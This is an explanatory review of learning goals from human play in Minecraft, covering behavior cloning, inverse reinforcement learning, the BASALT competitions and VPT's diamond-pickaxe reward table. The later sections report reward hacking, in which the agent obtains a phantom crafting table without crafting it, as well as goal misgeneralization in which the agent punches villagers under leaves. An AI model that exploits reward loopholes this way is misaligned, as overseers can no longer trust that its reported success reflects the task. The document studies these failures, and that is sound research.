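Douglas and colleagues stress that a larger model or more of the same data cannot remove these delusions, because the model already predicts its data correctly. They propose retraining it on its own actions. They describe a stock trader with private information who profits on every trade. A model trained on her trades, without that information, predicts a profit whatever trade it makes. If it trades and researchers add the results to its training data, it learns that its own purchases often lose money. In Minecraft, retraining the clone on its own play could teach it that its digs are not evidence of the goal, but it would learn which goal the user has only if someone judged or labeled the results.

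Ortega and colleagues propose having a live expert correct the learner, much as in DAgger, but the expert has to know the goal. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) describes a competition entry that could not use such corrections because no expert was available and the rules barred extra data.

Recordings can't replace the expert, because the recorded players never faced the agent's mistakes. If the agent digs where a player placed a plank, a researcher could switch to a recording that begins with a dig, but in the example the player in that recording is a miner with probability 0.77. Ortega and colleagues point out that this limitation would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of play. In 2021 they called learning such a policy from recordings alone an open problem.

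Asking the model for a successful outcome introduces another error. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. If the recorded players picked at random, two-thirds of the winners began with a heart, because only a quarter of those who began with a diamond picked two more. A model told to play like a winner therefore begins with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would pick two more diamonds and win if it began with one. It chooses its first move as if it would play the later ones as badly as the recorded players did.

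### Many rewards fit the same behavior

In the example, we assumed that players wanted either a house or a mine. With real recordings, someone has to infer the goals, and the players' behavior alone isn't enough to determine them.

Even when a player behaves optimally, many different reward functions can explain her behavior, as Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A reward of zero for everything fits any recording, because every behavior then scores the same. More realistic goals can also fit the same recording. A player who puts up four walls on her first evening may want a house, or only shelter from the monsters until morning. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

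People also make mistakes, so even more goals could explain the same recording. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and biases. Even an observer who knows her policy π perfectly can rule out only the pairs for which p(R) is not π. Every reward function still fits with some planner, such as one that produces π regardless of the reward.

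The house-builders show what this means in practice. A common model of imperfect choice, called Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βR), where R is its reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If a player digs with probability 0.1 and does something else with probability 0.9, then

β × (R_other − R_dig) = log 9 ≈ 2.2

We can infer only the product of β and the strength of the player's preference. With β = 1, she prefers not to dig by 2.2 units. With β = 0.1, that preference is ten times as strong, but she chooses carelessly. With β = −1, she prefers to dig by 2.2 units but usually does the opposite of what she wants. In all three cases she digs one time in ten, so watching more of her choices at this point can't distinguish them.

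It seems natural to pick the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so the policy's own length is roughly a lower limit. Three absurd explanations come close to that limit:

- The person wants nothing and just follows the policy.
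- She wants to perform each action exactly as she does and picks whatever pays most at once.
- She wants to avoid each of those actions and picks whatever pays least.

A sensible account of the player would also have to record how biased she is in each situation, which makes it longer. The paper argues for this but doesn't prove it. Its formal result also shows that flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length. So we can't use a preference for short explanations to distinguish someone who wants a house from someone who wants to avoid one and fails every time.

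### What cloning gives up

Behavior cloning avoids this problem because it doesn't require identifying a reward. All the explanations above predict the same actions, and the cloning loss depends only on the actions. A researcher can train a clone of the house-builders without deciding whether they dig by mistake or to get dirt.

The clone then digs one time in ten whether the digs were mistakes or had a purpose. It copies any mistakes, and if the digs had a purpose, it may dig when that purpose doesn't apply. An agent with the right reward could drop the mistakes and keep the useful digs. Armstrong and Mindermann write that a reward function is often preferable to imitation when the agent must outperform people, work in new environments or be interpretable. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that a reward function is compact and that an agent with somewhat different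 abilities can often still use it. If an agent can carry more blocks than a person, it could still pursue a reward for a finished house, but it would gain little from copying the person's trips back and forth.

Cloning also leaves no explicit reward to correct. If an agent has a reward for mining, someone can change it for a user who wants a house. The clone's preference for mining exists only as the 0.30 in a mixture, spread through the network's weights. Cloning doesn't resolve the uncertainty about what the players wanted, so the agent sometimes digs when the user doesn't want it to.

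### Ordinary assumptions about people

In everyday life nobody takes the reversed person seriously. People who watch someone build a house conclude that she wants one, and they usually agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They infer that people must share beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behavior, and that people could not have learned these beliefs from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. The result is therefore no obstacle to someone willing to supply such assumptions.

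In the example, assuming that people mostly do what serves their goals rules out a negative β. Fixing the value of β then determines how strongly the house-builders prefer not to dig. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch find that when choices are noisy in this way, behavior in one environment still fits several possible rewards. They show that these can be narrowed down by observing behavior under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting later rewards. For instance, one could watch the same builders in a treeless desert.

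However, if the assumption is wrong, the answer can be wrong too. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that most algorithms assume people are optimal or noisily optimal, and that this is wrong in most situations. If the house-builders dig on purpose, to get dirt for their walls, an algorithm that treats the digs as noise will infer that they dislike digging. An agent trained on the inferred reward might then build without dirt, even when wood is scarce. Assumptions about people in general also don't help tell house-builders from miners, because they rule out absurd goals and both of these goals are ordinary.

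### Longer context

A longer recording can reveal which of the two goals a player has. Suppose that some of the wood gatherers laid a plank floor before the moment in question, and that house-builders are nine times as likely as miners to have done so. Among the players who laid a floor, the share of miners is then about 0.05 instead of 0.30, and a clone that has learned this digs with probability 0.13, close to the house-builders' 0.1.

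This works well for predicting recorded players, because whether they laid a floor depended on their own goals. When the clone plays, its history is mostly its own actions. If it happens to lay a floor, it will probably go on to build a house, even for a user who wants to mine. Swamy and colleagues found in several continuous control tasks that cloned policies did worse when they could see the history, while learners that practiced in the environment used it to identify the hidden context.

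Context that the agent did not produce is more useful. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion shrinks when observations are rich enough to identify the task. If the user starts the agent beside her own half-built house with a chest full of planks, the first frame already suggests that the task is to build. The reply therefore holds to the extent that the user, rather than the agent, produced the context, and in a newly generated world she has produced none of it.

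### Unstated norms

Imitation also carries over rules that nobody wrote down or even noticed. Suppose that the fastest way to get planks is to tear down a villager's house, and that 2 percent of the house-builders do this. If a programmer rewards a finished house, adds a small bonus for speed, and doesn't think of the village, an agent that maximizes this reward will tear down the villager's house every time. A clone of the house-builders will do so in about 2 percent of its sessions, because the other 98 percent of players left the village alone, whether from habit or a liking for villages.

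This is an advantage over a hand-written reward, and it doesn't depend on knowing why the players behaved as they did. But the clone copies its demonstrators' norms, which may not suit the user. Most players in VPT's videos had a world to themselves, so emptying a village chest took nothing from another player. The foundation model empties chests too. Baker and colleagues warn that models trained this way may imitate inappropriate behavior as the method spreads to other domains. They mention that players could spell out offensive messages in blocks, though they expect this to be too rare for their model to reproduce.

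The drift described above can also affect a rare habit. If the 2 percent who tear down one house usually go on to the next, a clone that tears down one house by chance will tend to tear down more.

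## Tasks judged by people: house-building data and the BASALT competitions

A researcher can narrow the mixture of goals in a cloned policy by choosing which recordings it copies. If every recording shows someone building a house, the policy has no mining to imitate. Baker and colleagues tried this with two smaller datasets after training the VPT foundation model. The organizers of the 2021 and 2022 MineRL BASALT competitions also gave entrants recordings of four Minecraft tasks, then had people judge how well the resulting agents performed them.

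### Choosing the recordings

Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the policy (continued its training on a smaller, more specific dataset) so that it would get further in the first few minutes of a new game. For the first dataset, they searched the text accompanying their online videos for phrases such as "episode 1", "new world" and "from scratch", and kept the first five minutes of each matching video. This gave them about 3,000 hours of pseudo-labelled play.

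The second dataset cost about $8,000 and contains 420 hours of contractors building houses. Each contractor started in a newly generated world and had ten minutes to build a basic house from dirt, wood and sand, using only wooden or stone tools. A timer ended the session after 20 minutes. The recordings included the contractors' actual key presses.

Both datasets increased what the policy collected and made, compared with the foundation model:

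| Item | After early-game videos | After house-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 times as many | 7 times |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| All crafting | 5.5 times | 59 times |

Training on the early-game videos made the policy better at what it could already do but added no new behavior. After training on the house-building recordings, the policy also made wooden tools, mined cobblestone and made stone tools. Many contractors had spent their first two minutes doing this before they gathered material for the walls. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task because the house-building recordings, unlike the early-game videos, had true labels and came from the same game engine that the researchers used for testing.

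These figures suited Baker and colleagues, who were trying to improve early-game crafting, but none of them counts houses or shows whether the policy could build one that anyone would want. The figure for crafting tables gives some reason to doubt that it could. Multiplying the foundation model's hourly average by 213 gives about 40 tables, far more than the contractors made in an hour of ordinary play, and a person building one house needs only one table. The policy's test lasted an hour and no recording ran longer than 20 minutes, so perhaps the policy kept returning to the opening steps of a house-building session.

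The fine-tuned policy also raided villages more often than the foundation model did. The contractors were asked to build a basic house, and their instructions didn't mention villages. Recordings chosen by task include whatever else the players did while working on it.

Fine-tuning also revealed skills that the foundation model rarely showed. The model's play without a task had stopped improving long before training ended. But when Baker and colleagues took snapshots from different stages of that training and fine-tuned each one on the house-building recordings, the later snapshots kept doing better. The researchers started their reinforcement learning experiments from the early-game model.

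### Four tasks without a reward function

BASALT stands for "Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks", and MineRL is a Minecraft platform for AI research. The organizers chose tasks involving concepts that a program cannot easily detect, and supplied no reward function for any of them. In 2022, the tasks were as follows:

| Task | What the agent had to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
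| Find a cave | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and end the episode inside it | 3 minutes |
| Make a waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then "photograph" it by ending the episode with it in view | 5 minutes |
| Build an animal pen | Put up a pen beside a village house and enclose at least two animals of one kind, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| Build a village house | Build a house in the style of the village and in a suitable place, without harming the village, then show it from all sides | 12 minutes |

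Each full description was a paragraph long and included clarifications. Harming the village meant, for example, taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, or attacking villagers. The new house didn't have to copy another exactly, and the organizers said they would prefer slight variations within the same style. A person can apply these descriptions to cases the organizers didn't list, such as a house that blocks the village path.

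Entrants also received recordings of people doing the tasks. For the 2022 competition, 20 contractors and three members of the organizing team recorded 361 hours. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a paper on this dataset, counts a recording as successful if the player ended it deliberately instead of dying or running out of time. By that measure, 95 percent succeeded. In a few recordings, players strayed from the task. One who was supposed to look for a cave made stone tools instead, and in 67 recordings a player found a cave but kept exploring. The researchers estimate that such recordings make up less than 1 percent of the total.

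The recordings therefore show how players finish a task, but they contain no ratings of the results. Even an ugly house counts as a success if the player pressed the Escape key at the end.

The recordings also contain very little of the most important actions. In their proposal for the 2021 competition, Shah and colleagues describe a cloned agent that learned to walk up to waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but typically didn't make one. They suggest this happened because pouring water accounts for a tiny fraction of the players' actions. In the 2022 recordings, a waterfall session lasts 84 seconds on average, or about 1,680 frames, and pouring the water takes only a click. The cloning loss weights all frames equally, so a policy that walks like the players but never pours water has only a slightly higher loss, even though it fails the task completely.

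Learning when to stop is just as hard. A house-building session lasts 391 seconds on average, so the key press that ends it occurs about once in 7,800 frames. If a policy learned how often players end a session but not when, it would quit within the first minute in about 14 percent of attempts.

### Ratings from pairs of videos

The organizers showed a judge two videos of the same task in the same world, each with a different agent. The judge chose the better agent or called a draw. The organizers converted these answers into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for games that estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. A win over a strong opponent raises a rating more than a win over a weak one, and ratings based on few comparisons change the fastest.

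Scores on different tasks can have very different spreads, so the organizers normalized them before averaging:

normalized score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is an agent's rating on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all ratings on that task. If every agent performs about equally, σ is close to zero, and dividing by it would turn tiny differences into large ones. The organizers therefore never divided by less than 1.

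These scores rank the agents against each other but don't measure whether any of them did the task. If no entry had built a house, one would still have come first. For the same reason, scores from different years can't be compared.

### The 2021 competition

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in 2021. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55 for the three winning teams, and −0.21 for a baseline trained by behavior cloning. The organizers thought another round of judging might well change the order of the top three.

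On the house-building task, all the scores, including the baseline's, fell between −0.12 and 0.18. The spread was so small that the organizers must have divided by 1, which leaves the differences in TrueSkill's own units. The uncertainty of a single rating was typically about 0.7 in those units, more than twice the distance between the best and worst entries. The judges therefore did not find a reliable difference between any team's house-building and plain cloning. Across all tasks, 80 percent of their answers in 2021 were draws.

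The winning team, KAIROS, trained a policy to walk to suitable places by imitating recordings. It also trained a classifier on about 82,000 labeled images to recognize things such as caves, animals and mountains. Scripts written by the team controlled most of the agent's other behavior. KAIROS scored 2.81 on waterfalls, far ahead of the other teams, and won a separate prize for the most human-like behavior, even though much of that behavior was scripted.

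The second-placed team, obsidian, used only the recordings. Its method, inverse Q-learning, learns a function from them that implicitly represents both a reward and a policy. The team gave its agent a network with memory, so on the waterfall task the agent learned to stay close after placing the water and end the episode there instead of wandering off. Shah and colleagues write that this often determined whether the agent succeeded. The agent also tended to end episodes too early, so the team had to restrict when it could do so.

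The competition was supposed to encourage learning from human feedback. Its rules allowed up to ten hours of live feedback during training, but none of the top teams used any.

### Starting from VPT in 2022

For the second competition, the organizers provided VPT models and changed the baseline to a VPT model fine-tuned on the task recordings. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give these normalized scores for the three leading teams, the baseline and the players added for comparison:

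| Task | Human player 2 | Human player 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Cloning baseline | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| Animal pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

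All the submitted agents could now get around the Minecraft world, which Milani and colleagues attributed to VPT. The agents differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and whether their actions formed a coherent whole. The baseline beat the random agent on every task, but on the house-building task its rating was only 0.74 higher than the random agent's and 2.70 below the lower-rated human player's.

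GoUp, the winning team, fine-tuned VPT on the cave recordings and used it to move the agent. The team also trained separate networks on nearly 26,000 labeled images to recognize caves, animals, flat ground and mountaintops. Once the agent had found flat ground for a house, scripts leveled the site if necessary, then put up the pillars, walls and door in a fixed order.

The leading house-building agent therefore hadn't learned to build houses from the recordings. GoUp's programmers wrote a script for building a house so that they didn't have to define a nice one. This works if users will accept the house it builds, but a different kind of house would need a new script. GoUp's lead was largest on the waterfall and house tasks. UniTeam did better on the cave task, which mostly involves walking and looking around.

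UniTeam instead used VPT to turn each situation in the recordings into a list of numbers, and did the same for the agent's current situation. The agent found the closest match in the recordings and copied what that player did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds) at most, so it followed one player at a time instead of a mixture of all of them.

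The third team, voggite, stayed closest to ordinary cloning. It gave more weight to rare actions during training, which addresses the problem of agents never pouring the waterfall. It also hand-coded what the agent should do after certain actions. For example, after emptying the bucket, the agent should start climbing down the mountain to take a picture of the waterfall. With these changes, voggite clearly beat the baseline on three tasks but not on the animal pen.

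### What the judges noticed

In 2022, judges picked a winner from each pair of videos, answered detailed questions about the pair, and justified their choice in at least 100 characters. The organizers recruited the judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk and tested their knowledge of Minecraft. The resulting dataset contains 3,049 comparisons by 65 judges.

For the house, the judges said whether either player had harmed the village. They then compared the players on location, choice of blocks, match with the village's style, removal of misplaced blocks and the look of the house. They also compared how much each result resembled a house and how human-like each player seemed. In one written justification that Milani and colleagues reproduce, a judge preferred a player for building a house but added that "he failed to use the appropriate type of block."

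The separate answers show failures that a yes-or-no test would miss. GoUp's agent made waterfalls about as reliably as the human players, but the judges found that it chose worse locations and took worse pictures. With a reward of 1 for every waterfall, it would have scored nearly as well as a person. On the cave task, the agent was reasonably good at reaching areas likely to have caves but had trouble finding the caves themselves, and Milani and colleagues suspect its cave detector was the cause.

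No single answer is enough either. Milani and colleagues advise checking that the random agent scores poorly on every question except the one about harm, because an agent that achieves nothing also does little damage. If a programmer used only the answer about harm as a reward, the best policy would be to stand still.

The researchers also looked for simpler measures in the recordings. Players click the right mouse button about 180 times when building a house, mostly to place blocks, so an agent that never clicks it has almost certainly failed. They recommend using such counts to monitor training but warn against optimizing them, because an agent could easily exploit them.

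The two human players in the comparison had co-written the *BEDD* paper, so they knew the tasks unusually well. No learned agent beat them on any of the judges' questions, and in 2023 Milani and colleagues wrote that no agent had yet matched human performance on these tasks.

Judges called a draw in 44 percent of comparisons for both the pen and the house, compared with 28 percent for the cave. The overall draw rate was far below the 80 percent recorded in 2021, though the organizers had also switched from a small pool of hired contractors to Mechanical Turk. They collected extra answers for the pen and house to get stable ratings.

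The judges supplied a contrast between better and worse that the recordings lack. Nearly all the recordings show people completing the task, and each shows one acceptable house in one village. A policy can learn from them which blocks players tend to use in a desert village, but not how far a house can differ from its neighbors before people stop thinking it fits in. Judges can recognize a house that differs too much, including one that no human player would have built.

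The judges' answers still don't measure what a particular user wants. Shah and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal that judges may overlook important details or give too much weight to unimportant ones. They don't see this as a major problem in a contest, where the aim is to satisfy the judges, but say that in real use someone would have to check whether the judgments match what is valuable. A rating also pools 65 people's opinions, and the owner of a village may have a different idea of its style.

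### Training on comparisons

Judging is too expensive to replace a reward function directly during training. The 2022 evaluation cost $14,849, or about $4.87 per usable comparison, and reinforcement learning can require hundreds of thousands of episodes. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the judges' choices, and use its output as the reward. In a common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the network gives each video a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers video A to video B is

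P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that judges will choose A 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

NotYourRL, the third-placed team in 2021, tried a reward model but ran out of time to collect human judgments, so it generated the comparisons automatically. It ranked clips of human players above clips of the agent, the agent's clips above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these preferences with more than 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its rewards didn't visibly improve the agent's behavior, so the team submitted an agent trained only by imitation.

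Shah and colleagues suggest that the clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. A network can distinguish a person from an untrained agent by how smoothly the view turns, without learning anything about waterfalls. The automatic labels also never compared two competent attempts, where a judge's opinion would be most useful.

Two teams used VPT with preference learning in 2022. KAIROS attached a reward model to the VPT network and trained its agent on both the recordings and people's choices between videos of the agent. KABasalt spent much of its effort making VPT work with existing reinforcement learning software. They scored −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the cloning baseline, though both won research prizes. The low scores are weak evidence against the approach, because KABasalt was still developing its system and GoUp had achieved a lot in the same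 contest by putting hand-written knowledge into scripts.

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) uses preferences for a narrower purpose. The researchers start with an agent that has learned several behaviors by imitating players of a console game, and they try to make it perform one of them consistently. Their procedure is modeled on how chatbots are trained. After imitation on a large dataset, they fine-tune the agent on a narrower one, train a reward model on preferences, and then train the agent on that model's rewards. They found it helpful to build the reward model from the imitation-trained network, which has already learned to interpret the images on the screen. They also added a stage called preference fine-tuning, which made the process substantially more efficient.

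In the earlier example of wood gatherers, this would mean selecting for house-building in a clone that builds in 70 percent of its sessions and mines in the other 30 percent. A comparison reveals the user's goal only if one video shows building and the other shows mining, which happens in 42 percent of random pairs. At the price of the 2022 evaluation, each informative comparison would cost about $12.

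Selection becomes much more expensive when the desired behavior is rare. If a clone builds an acceptable house in only 1 percent of its sessions, about 2 percent of random pairs contain exactly one such house, so each informative answer costs nearly $250. If the clone never builds one, judges cannot find a good house however many comparisons they make.

Even when selection succeeds, it produces the same behavior for every user. Someone who wanted a house and later a mine would have to supply new comparisons and wait for another round of training.

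## The diamond pickaxe agent: adding a written reward

VPT's best-known result depended on a hand-written reward function. After training a policy to imitate players from video, Baker and colleagues trained it further by reinforcement learning until it could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe. As far as they knew, no earlier program had done this. They could write a reward for this goal because a program can easily check whether a player has a pickaxe, whereas it is hard to score how nice a house is. They used the recordings mainly to get the agent to try things worth rewarding.

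### The reward table

The agent began each ten-minute episode in a new survival world with no items. With a reward only for the finished pickaxe, it would almost never have received one. The researchers therefore worked backward from the pickaxe and rewarded every item needed to make it, down to logs. They also rewarded coal, torches and a few spare logs, which they expected a human player to find useful.

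| Item | Number rewarded | Points for each | Points in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
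| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 | 8 for three |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 | 8 for one |

Each kind of wooden or stone item was worth 1 point, each kind that involves coal was worth 2, each kind of iron item 4, and each kind of diamond item 8. The researchers divided the points for each kind by the number of those items a player needs. If every plank had earned a full point, 20 planks would have been worth as much as 20 crafting tables, and the agent might have kept making planks instead of moving on.

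An agent that collects every limited item in full, mines three diamonds and makes one diamond pickaxe earns 8 + 4 + 12 + 16 = 40 points. It can earn more because the researchers set no limit on diamonds and diamond pickaxes, so that the agent would keep going after the first. It can also score well without making a diamond pickaxe, since 24 of the 40 points come before the first diamond.

The limits on the other items prevent an agent from looping for points as the boat in CoastRunners did, but the rewards can still encourage bad play. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way for it to earn points for cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but then it has no table on which to make the stone pickaxe. A good player would pick the table up first, which takes a few seconds and earns no points. Rewards are also still far apart near the end, because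 human players often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe.

Some items in the table turned out not to matter. The agent rarely collected the spare logs, placed its torches or burned coal when smelting. The researchers had based the table on what they thought a person would need for the job and did not revise it to suit the agent.

### Exploring like a player

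To help an agent find its first rewards, researchers often add an entropy bonus, which gives the agent extra reward for acting unpredictably. When all actions look equally good, an agent with this bonus picks among them at random. This works when there are few actions or when rewards come often, but it fails in Minecraft played with a mouse and keyboard, where random key presses almost never produce a log of wood.

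Baker and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy:

L = ρ × KL(π_pt, π_θ), where KL(π_pt, π_θ) = Σ_a π_pt(a) log [π_pt(a) / π_θ(a)]

Here π_pt is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, π_θ is the policy in training, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability. When the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, the penalty makes it act like the players in the videos. OpenAI likewise argues in its announcement that copying people is probably a much more useful way to explore than acting at random.

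The penalty also protects skills that the agent does not yet use. The foundation model's training videos showed players smelting iron in a furnace. The model never got that far in its own play, but it may have learned something about how to smelt. During reinforcement learning, that ability earns no reward until the agent can reliably gather wood, stone and ore. Meanwhile, each update that improves its wood-gathering changes the same network, and the ability to smelt can disappear before it is useful, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

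The penalty discourages the agent from forgetting things that players sometimes do. Suppose that in some situation the cloned policy opens the inventory with probability 0.02. If training reduces this to 0.0001, the KL divergence is about 0.09, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Baker and colleagues found that when the penalty's strength, ρ, was too large, the agent could not properly optimize the reward, and when it was too small, the agent lost its skills. They started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training. By the end, after about 4,000 rounds, ρ was 0.2 × 0.9995^4000 ≈ 0.027, so the penalty was much weaker but still present.

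Training still took a lot of computing, even though the agent started from a model trained on recordings. The agent played roughly 1.4 million episodes over six days, using 80 graphics processors and nearly 57,000 ordinary processors. It practiced for around 200,000 hours of game time, almost three times the length of the videos behind the foundation model. To save computing, the researchers used a version of the foundation model with 248 million weights instead of half a billion.

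### Four training runs

The researchers ran reinforcement learning from different starting points with the same reward table:

| Starting point | Average reward | What the agent learned to get |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Occasional sticks, from breaking leaves |
| Foundation model, with KL penalty | About 13 | Everything up to furnaces and iron ore |
| Early-game model, with KL penalty | About 25 | Everything, including some diamond pickaxes |
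| Early-game model, without KL penalty | Stalled early | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The agent with random weights never learned to collect logs reliably, even though the table offered a point for them.

The agent that started from the foundation model got stuck at smelting. Baker and colleagues think the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt an ingot, even with the materials in hand, for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior. The early-game model, which they had fine-tuned on the first minutes of new games, got past this step and went on to obtain diamonds.

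Without the penalty, the early-game model stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes. It had learned to get only the four items that it could already get before reinforcement learning, which are worth at most 4 points in total. The researchers also had to use a much lower learning rate for this run, the best of five they tried, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the penalty. At the normal rate, the agent without a penalty did not even learn to collect logs. The researchers suspect that the penalty also keeps any single update from changing the policy too much. It may therefore have helped both by preserving skills and by allowing a higher learning rate.

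A model that plays better at first is not necessarily a better starting point for training with a reward. The model fine-tuned on house-building recordings could already make stone tools, and its reward rose faster at first in a preliminary comparison. After 800,000 episodes, however, the early-game model overtook it and showed signs of smelting iron. That comparison used a simpler reward table and a stronger penalty. Each result in this part of the project comes from a single training run, so the small difference between the two models could be partly luck. The gaps among the four main runs are much larger.

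### The agent beside human players

Baker and colleagues had also asked contractors to make a diamond pickaxe, starting from a new world with an empty inventory:

| Item | Agent's episodes | Contractors' sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent had ten minutes and the contractors had 20, but the human figures almost certainly cover only the first ten minutes, so the comparison is fair in that respect. One of the paper's captions describes the contractors' rates as the share who got each item within ten minutes. The paper also gives a median time for getting a diamond, but not for the diamond pickaxe, because too few sessions produced a pickaxe. At least half of the sessions must therefore have reached a diamond within 20 minutes, so the 15 percent in the table has to be the ten-minute rate.

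Even so, the contractors knew they had 20 minutes and may not have hurried, while the agent had trained under the ten-minute limit from the start. The agent's lead on iron pickaxes and diamonds supports little more than the paper's description of it as "human-level" on those two items.

The agent was much worse than the contractors at getting from a first diamond to the pickaxe. About four in five contractors who had a diamond within ten minutes also had the pickaxe by then, while only about one in eight of the agent's successful diamond hunts produced one. An agent that finds one diamond still needs two more and a crafting table. The average reward of 25 doesn't show this weakness, because most of it comes from the steps before diamonds.

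With reinforcement learning, the agent went beyond repeating the players' habits. It developed efficient digging patterns, searched caves, returned to crafting tables it had placed earlier, and burned its old wooden pickaxes as fuel once it moved on to iron. Burning an old pickaxe makes sense when the goal is to get a diamond pickaxe as fast as possible, but a cloned policy would do it only as often as the players did.

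### Phantom crafting

The reward table also had a loophole, which Dharna and colleagues described in 2026. In Minecraft's recipe book, a player can click on an item to lay out its ingredients in the crafting grid. If the player closes the inventory before the ingredients appear, the item can show up in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use it and the game doesn't count it as crafted, but the reward function treated it as obtained.

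The agent that started from the foundation model learned to do this with the crafting table. It earned the point for a table without using any planks, but then had no real table on which to make a wooden pickaxe. This is reward hacking, but unlike the boat's endless lap, the trick earns reward only once. A real table earns the same single point and also lets the agent go on to get a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a furnace, which are worth 4 points together. The trick therefore lowers the score of an agent that already gets those items, but not of one that doesn't get them yet. After the trick, making a real table presumably earns nothing by itself, because the reward counts only one crafting table.

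Discounting later rewards during training also strengthens the incentive to collect earlier ones. Baker and colleagues multiplied each reward by 0.999 for every action that comes before it, so a point earned a minute from now, after 1,200 actions, is worth only about 0.3 points now.

The KL penalty did not prevent the exploit, probably in part because it compares the two policies action by action. Players often click on the recipe book and close the inventory, so an agent can do these things in quick succession without taking any action that looks very unlike a player's. The early-game model did not settle on the exploit. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers think this model already had a strong habit of making and using real tables, because nearly all its training data showed people doing so. Once an agent regularly gets the later rewards, it also has a reason to abandon the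 exploit if it finds it again.

The newer account and the original paper differ on how much damage the exploit did. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' view that it was the main reason the run from the foundation model failed to learn even what is needed to make a pickaxe. But Baker and colleagues found that this run learned to make furnaces and mine iron ore, which requires a wooden and a stone pickaxe. They blamed smelting for its failure. Jeff Clune is an author of both papers, so the newer account may describe an earlier run, or it may overstate the problem. The 2022 results are better evidence of how far the published run got. The newer account gives no figures for how often the agent used the trick.

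A programmer could probably have closed this loophole by rewarding the game's own count of crafted items instead of what appears in the inventory.

### The villager under the leaves

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, examined the finished diamond pickaxe agent to find out how it makes decisions. They noticed that it sometimes attacked villagers standing under trees, but the villagers quickly ran away and the agent stopped attacking. To study this, the researchers held a villager in brown clothes in place with four invisible blocks and put leaves and logs above his head. In roughly 30 percent of episodes, the agent punched him to death, which takes about 20 punches.

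Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a situation unlike its training. They also say the agent mistakes the villager for a tree, which is a different fault. If the agent takes the villager for a tree trunk, its goal may be the intended one, collecting logs, and the error is in its perception. If it has instead learned something like "hit the brown upright thing under the leaves", it may be following a rule that matched log collecting in training but no longer does.

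Several of their observations are consistent with the agent mistaking the villager for a tree trunk. The agent stops targeting the villager when it moves, which a trunk wouldn't do. In one recorded episode, it punched the villager for about three seconds, the time it takes to break a log, then looked up and started on the logs above. The researchers also mapped which parts of the screen most affected the agent's output. From a distance, these were more often a tree's leaves than its trunk, and the villager was standing under leaves.

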